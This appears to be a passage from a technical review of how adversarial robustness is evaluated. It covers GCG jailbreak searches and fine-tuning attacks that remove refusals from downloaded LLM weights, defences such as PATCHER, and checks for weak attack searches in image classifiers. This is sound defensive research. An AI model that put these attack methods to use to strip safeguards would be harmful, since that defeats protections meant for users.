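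Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to hidden layers, where the search changes the numbers the model computes partway through. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested a version with a few PGD steps against a 50-step GCG search. GCG succeeded on 47.0% of requests, compared with 53.5% after ordinary safety training. The method helped much more against rewriting, where success fell from 95.5% to 55.0%. The model was small, with 1.5 billion parameters. The GCG test was also short, and a longer search could find more failures.

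### Simulating a longer fine-tuning attack

The same paper is mainly about a different attack, in which someone downloads a model's weights and trains it further on harmful examples until it stops refusing. This attack changes the weights instead of the input, and its steps are training updates. A defender can simulate it in an inner loop, but a real attack may take thousands of steps. TAR, an earlier defence, simulates 64 steps and starts a new simulation for every update of the defended model.

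The paper's method, PATCHER, reuses each simulated attack many times. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to lower

$$\alpha L(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)L(\theta)$$

where L is the loss on safe answers and α is 0.5. The model thus learns to answer safely both with and without the harmful change to its weights. PATCHER repeats this cycle 15 times, for a total of 4,500 simulated attack steps. Simulating a new 300-step attack for every update would take 4.5 million. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

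The test attack took 2,000 steps on a mixture of 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. Afterwards, the model trained with PATCHER complied with 18.2% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 56.0% for the model given ordinary safety training. PATCHER gave little protection with 50 simulated steps. Robustness improved quickly as the number of simulated steps rose from 50 to 300, and further increases brought smaller gains.

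TAR did much worse, at 91.2%, but this is weak evidence that 64 steps are too few. TAR had been cut to 250 updates to match the other methods' budgets, and it did worse than ordinary safety training.

The paper supports longer simulations with a bound on the relative error of the training gradient:

$$\sigma \le \eta\big(M_-T_{\text{test}} + M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big)+O(\eta^2)$$

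Here η is the learning rate, T_train and T_test are the numbers of simulated and real attack steps, and M₋, M₊ and G are constants that describe the two losses. More simulated steps shrink the second term. But with 2,000 test steps, raising T_train from 50 to 300 reduces the gap between T_test and T_train by only 13%, from 1,950 to 1,700, while the measured robustness improved a great deal. The bound also keeps falling until T_train reaches 2,000, although the gains in robustness faded much earlier. The researchers suggest that a longer simulation drifts away from the real attack because the two use different harmful examples. That may explain why the gains faded, but the bound explains little of the measured results.

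The measured improvement depends heavily on the judge. With the main judge, PATCHER's average across three benchmarks was 30 points lower than that of ordinary safety training. With four other judges, it was only 3 to 6 points lower. A person who labelled a sample of answers agreed with 74% to 81% of the main judge's "harmful" labels, so its figures have some basis, but the true benefit could be much smaller than 30 points.

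The defence also worked less well when the attack settings changed. Changing only the optimizer in the test raised the average attack success rate from 4.0% to 44.9%, and a higher learning rate with one form of fine-tuning raised it above 60%. The simulated attacks in training had all used the same optimizer and learning rate, so the researchers suggest varying both.

### Training compute against attack compute

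A defender who trains against longer searches has to expect attackers to run longer searches too. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured how the defender's and attacker's budgets trade off. It mainly tested classifiers built from language models, such as spam detectors, because a wrong label is easier to verify than a harmful answer. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters.

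Each round of adversarial training used GCG to attack 200 new examples and added them to a growing pool. The model then trained on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some unchanged. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from more than 90% to less than 20%. The training also helped against a stronger version of the attack.

They then plotted the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate against the compute used for adversarial training, on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the training compute forces the attacker to double theirs. On the spam task, every model size had a slope below 1. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would only force the attacker to use twice as much. The slope compares growth rates, not total compute. A defender trains the model once, while an attacker who searches separately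 for each input uses more compute every time.

For the same amount of training compute, larger models took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this continues as models grow. That is a long extrapolation from one kind of training on fairly small models, and attackers can also change where they search. The models had trained against strings added at the end of the text, and no model size reliably stayed robust when the attack put its string at the beginning. Howe and colleagues also note that they trained with GCG, and that a search on internal vectors that takes less compute could make the trend more favorable to the defender.

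## How to tell whether a search was strong enough

On small networks, a tester can compare a search's result with the exact answer, and in auctions they can compare it with a lower bound on regret. For most systems neither is available, so the tester has to check for signs that the search failed. Each check detects particular kinds of failure, and a search can pass several and still miss many bad inputs.

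### The 2018 and 2019 guidelines

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the group broke six of these completely and one partially. Their searches ran for between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how many each needed to converge. They also listed five signs of masked gradients, which Carlini and colleagues built into a much longer checklist the next year. The table gives the main checks.

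| Check | Warning sign | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot accuracy against steps, then double the steps | Accuracy is still falling | A search that stopped too early | A search stuck on the wrong peak or at a zero gradient |
| Remove the limit ε | Accuracy stays above zero | Useless gradients or faulty code | Bad inputs that are hard to find only when ε is small |
| Raise ε in stages | Accuracy goes up | An unfinished search | A search that misses a similar share at every ε |
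| Compare with a single FGSM step | One step breaks more images | An iterative search stuck at a local peak | Weaknesses that both attacks share |
| Run a gradient-free attack | It breaks images that survived the gradient search | Masked gradients | A bumpy loss or random components that hinder both |
| Try bad inputs found on a similar model | They break images that survived | Masked gradients | Bad inputs specific to the tested model |
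| Try 100,000 or more random changes per image | Any error the search missed | A badly broken search | Bad inputs that fill little of the permitted set |

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps because no fixed number suits every model. With ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect gradient searches with a step size of one brightness level to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. Gradient-free attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, and they cite one case in which even a gradient search needed a million steps.

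Removing the limit is a useful check because the search can then turn the image into a picture of something else. Even at ε = 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, it can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a version of PGD with momentum failed this check on a ballot-reading network, leaving 16% accuracy with no effective limit. A second warning sign was that one FGSM step reduced accuracy to 0% on another version of the network, while none of the iterative attacks did. The paper then concentrated on improving one attack, because adding more attacks of the same kind would have revealed little.

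A tester can also run the same search on two sets of permitted changes, one of which contains the other. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited the sum of all changes to an image, then added a limit on each colour value. On one ImageNet model, Auto-PGD succeeded on 63.50% of images under the first rule and 67.25% under the stricter one. The first rule permits every change that the stricter one does, so the first search must have missed bad inputs for at least 3.75% of the images. A different attack reached 76.00% under the first rule, so the comparison probably revealed only some of the misses.

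Testers should compare gradient-based attacks with gradient-free and transferred attacks image by image. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One defence did well against attacks that used its own gradients, but its accuracy collapsed under attacks that had no access to the defence and under attacks that used gradients from a substitute.

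Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some useless defences to pass every item, and they note that the adversarial training from Mądry's group does not.

### Where the thousand-step advice came from

Doldo and colleagues describe 1,000 or more steps as the long-standing recommendation and trace it to a web page, Carlini's *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018). Carlini wrote, "I would recommend 1000 iterations as a safe starting point", and added that some situations might need more. He thought that a tester could test correctly with 10 or 100 steps, but only with much more care. He also argued that any realistic attacker who could run 100 steps could also run 1,000.

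The page grew out of a conference talk. Athalye and Carlini (2018) were less definite in their slides, where they recommended "more than 100 (or 1000?)" steps. The page is dated 26 May 2018 but describes the July talk in the past tense, so Carlini must have written part of it later.

Carlini has since marked the page as out of date and refers readers to the 2019 guidelines, which set no minimum number of steps and instead call for checking convergence. The original figure came from tests on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and a step size of 1, where he had always seen convergence within 1,000 steps. A budget of 1,000 steps is a reasonable start for similar tests, but if a search starts cycling after 35 steps, the remaining 965 don't improve it.

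### Measurable signs of a failed search

Plots need someone to interpret them. Pintor and colleagues therefore defined six signs of failure that software can check:

- **Missing gradient:** the gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error.
- **Unstable loss:** at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 from the image, the loss differs from its original value by 10% or more on average.
- **Silent success:** the search discarded an error that it had already found.
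- **Unfinished search:** the best loss so far was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps.
- **Failed transfer:** the change fools the stand-in model used for the search but not the real one.
- **Failed unlimited attack:** the search finds no error even without a limit on ε.

For the unfinished search, let B(t) be the best loss found by step t of an n-step search. The software computes

$$D=\frac{|B(n)-B(n-10)|}{\max_t B(t)-\min_t B(t)}$$

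and gives a warning if D is 1% or more. The two-pixel example from the first section shows what this can and cannot detect. After two steps the loss had risen from 1.5 to 1.9, and 0.256 of that 0.4 came from the last step. Measured over one step instead of ten, D is 64%, a clear warning. But the search that got stuck in the inferior corner stops improving, so D falls to zero and the software gives no warning.

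Pintor and colleagues re-tested seven defences on 100 images each. The table gives each defence's accuracy under the original attack, the better of two Auto-PGD versions, and an attack repaired according to the signs.

| Defence | Signs in the original test | Original | Auto-PGD | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Missing gradient, failed unlimited attack | 95% | 0% | 1% |
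| Layers that keep only the largest values | Unstable loss, silent success, unfinished search, failed unlimited attack | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable loss, silent success, unfinished search | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of varied networks | Unfinished search, failed unlimited attack | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector from a multi-part defence | Unfinished search, failed unlimited attack | 77% | 3% | 1% |
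| JPEG compression | Missing gradient, failed transfer | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Unfinished search, failed unlimited attack | 75% | 2% | 3% |

All seven original tests showed at least two signs, while two tests that Pintor and colleagues considered sound showed none. This is good evidence that the signs detect known mistakes, but weak evidence of how common such mistakes are, because the group mostly chose defences that others had already broken. Two sound tests are also too few to estimate the rate of false alarms.

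Pintor and colleagues then ran Auto-PGD on six other robust models, and all six showed the last sign. Without a limit on ε, the search failed on all ten sampled images for one model and on two to five of the ten for the others. They concluded that the published robustness figures for these models might be unreliable.

That may be too pessimistic, because a search can fail far from the original image and still work well within 8/255 of it. No attack listed on RobustBench has lowered the accuracy of the Carmon model, one of the six, more than half a percentage point below the AutoAttack figure. The sign is a good reason to try another loss, but it does not show that the measured accuracy is badly wrong.

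The software checks three of the signs on only ten images to save computation. If a problem affects 5% of images, a sample of ten will miss it 60% of the time.

### Planting a bad input

The signs show whether a search behaved normally, but not whether it can find a bad input in the model under test. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, check this directly by planting one. For each test image, the procedure is:

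1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Draw random points well inside the permitted set around the image, and one or more points on its boundary.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original image and the inner points in one class and the boundary points in the other. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its outputs cover the same range as the original network's.
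5. Run the original attack on the modified network.

Each boundary point is now a permitted change that alters the classification, so an adequate attack should find an error. Zimmermann and colleagues count an attack as passing if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. They also try about as many random points as the attack made queries, to make sure the test isn't too easy.

The original attacks failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences. Nobody had yet broken two of those 11. For one of the two, the original attack found the planted input for only 4% of images, and the evaluation code had let the network's batch-normalization statistics change during the attack. With that fixed and the number of PGD steps raised from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted input, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence used a detector to reject suspicious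 images, but its developers had attacked only the classifier. An attack on both lowered accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The two flawed evaluations that passed the test did so for different reasons. In one, the attack moved images away from the class that the network predicted instead of the correct class, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test missed this bug because the modified network makes no mistakes on unchanged images. The other evaluation was of Feature Scattering, a defence for which random points succeeded on more than 75% of images, so even a poor attack could pass.

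Testers can make the planted input harder to find by moving the new decision boundary closer to it. On one defence, PGD had left 32.32% accuracy on the real model, Auto-PGD 8.16% and FAB 0.71%. In a harder test, PGD and Auto-PGD found fewer of the planted inputs, while FAB still found all of them. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack passes, then comparing the attack with random sampling. This gives the tester a lot of freedom, so a report should also state the final difficulty and the success rate of random sampling.

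An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the improved attacks failed it but broke the defences they targeted. Passing is limited evidence that a search was strong enough, because real bad inputs may be much harder to reach than the planted ones.

### Can the search path predict robustness?

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* concludes that average loss curves from a short search are a poor guide to whether a longer one would find more. It compares two small networks, one trained with ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.2. After 20 steps, their average losses were 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%.

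This comparison is misleading because the study recorded the losses at ε = 0.1 but measured those accuracies at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar loss curves went with similar robustness. The result shows that a loss curve at one ε cannot predict robustness at a larger ε, but it doesn't show that loss curves are uninformative.

Steady gradients are not a sign of robustness. In the study, the average cosine between successive gradients at the first step was 0.76 for the network trained with the smaller ε and only 0.20 for the other, which was slightly more robust even at ε = 0.1. The study's preferred measure is the number of steps until each image fails, but this partly repeats the usual measurement, because the share of images that never fail is the accuracy from a single start.

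*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* gives better evidence that search paths can help. On one encoder, it compared images with similar results after ten steps. After 200 steps, 91.7% of images survived if the first step had worked about as well as a linear approximation predicted, but only 33.3% survived if the first step had fallen short and later steps had made up the difference. A tester can use this to decide which images most need a longer search.

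### Why a flat curve is not proof

Papers often treat a flat curve as evidence that a search has found nearly everything. *MemLoss* (2025) reports that extra steps and restarts barely lowered its model's accuracy, and concludes that the attack was near its full strength and the gradients were not masked. The paper also tested the model with AutoAttack, which gives better evidence.

Suppose that 1,000 inputs survive a search, and 20 new random starts on each find nothing. Suppose also that 50 of the inputs have a bad input nearby that one start in 1,000 would reach. The tester has made 50 × 20 = 1,000 attempts on those inputs, so the chance of seeing no success is

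$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

The tester would therefore see a perfectly flat curve 37% of the time. On average, the 20 starts break about one input, which lowers the survival rate by 0.1 percentage points. Breaking a given one of the 50 inputs with 95% probability takes about 3,000 starts.

After the 20,000 failed runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the average chance of success per run is below about 0.015%. Even so, 150 of the 1,000 inputs could be breakable if each run on them had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If that chance were 1 in 100,000, all 1,000 inputs could be breakable and the tester would still see no success 82% of the time.

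Finding the 50 by repetition also takes a lot of computation. The tester does not know which inputs they are, so 3,000 starts on all 1,000 survivors take 3 million runs, or 300 million forward-and-backward passes at 100 steps each. A different loss changes the slopes the search follows, so many more starting points may lead to the error. If it raised each start's chance of finding the error from one in 1,000 to one in 20, then 20 starts would break about 32 of the 50 inputs, and 59 starts would give a 95% chance of breaking any one of them. Better starting points also raise this chance, because more runs begin where the slopes lead to an error.

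If the gradient is zero or misleading at every start, more restarts cannot help, and the tester has to change the loss, the gradient or the kind of search. Even where restarts do help, a better search can still outperform a weaker one that also uses them. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that accuracy fell as restarts increased, but that its improved search still did better than the older version when both used several restarts.

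Differences between runs are another reason to keep searching. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) ran a random search 1,000 times per image. For many images, the runs ended with different losses and different sizes of change, which the paper takes as evidence of many local optima. However, the search changes one random colour value at a time, and its first phase stops as soon as it causes an error. Its runs could therefore end at different points even on a loss with a single peak, which weakens this evidence.

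### What a report should state

Readers can judge a search only if they know its settings. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report every attack's settings, especially the number of steps. The cases in earlier sections suggest a fuller list of what to report.

| Item | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Steps and step size | How far the search could travel, and whether that covers the full range of 2ε |
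| Restarts | How rare a starting point the search could be expected to find, and whether the tester kept the worst result for each input |
| Loss | Whether high confidence could hide the gradient, and whether the search targeted particular wrong answers |
| Starting points | Whether runs began at the original input, at random points or at chosen ones |
| Stopping rule | Whether runs ended at the first error, at a cycle or after a fixed number of steps, and which candidate the software returned |
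| Total cost | How many forward and backward passes each surviving input received |
| The curve | Whether the result was still changing with more steps and with more restarts |

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) tested navigation policies with ten steps of ε/5, just enough for the search to cross the permitted range. It repeated the test with five starts as a check, but kept the one-start figures in its main table for comparison with earlier work. For the five starts, it reports the lowest success rate of any run. Taking the worst result for each episode instead would give an equal or lower rate.

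Carlini and colleagues also prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long table of similar ones, and they ask developers to release their code and trained models. Athalye's group spent five times as long rebuilding the nine ICLR defences as attacking them.

### Fixed tests and adapted attacks

A fixed test treats every model the same way and leaves model developers fewer settings to choose badly. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. A fixed test also takes little of a researcher's time, so it is practical for comparing dozens of models.

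A defence can stop one particular attack without making the model more robust. Carlini compares this to a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. Changing the shift to 14 defeats an attacker who always shifts back by 13, but the cipher is no more secure. He therefore considers a test fundamentally flawed if nobody has tried to break the specific defence.

The table of seven defences supports both views. On four of them, Auto-PGD either came within two points of the repaired attack or beat it. On the other three, it left accuracy 12, 19 and 50 points higher than the repaired attack did. Those three had random components, abrupt jumps in their outputs or a compression step that blocks gradients, and the repaired attacks dealt with these features directly. For example, the attack on JPEG compression used an approximate gradient for the compression step.

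*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes how researchers adapt an attack to a particular defence. They read the defence's paper and code for possible weaknesses, write a loss that gradient descent can follow, choose a method to optimize it, and revise both as they learn from failures. The paper reports breaking 13 defences this way, even though the developers had already tried adapted attacks of their own. An adapted attack can therefore still be a weak test, and its success depends on the skill and persistence of the people who build it.

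Adapting an attack to a defence also takes time. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, writes that he and three colleagues spent two months on those 13 defences. If they worked full-time, that is about two and a half weeks of one researcher's time per defence. For an ordinary adversarially trained network, where AutoAttack's estimate has rarely been far wrong, this work will usually change the result little. For a defence with a new component, AutoAttack is only the minimum test, and its developers should allow time for an adapted attack before they publish a figure.
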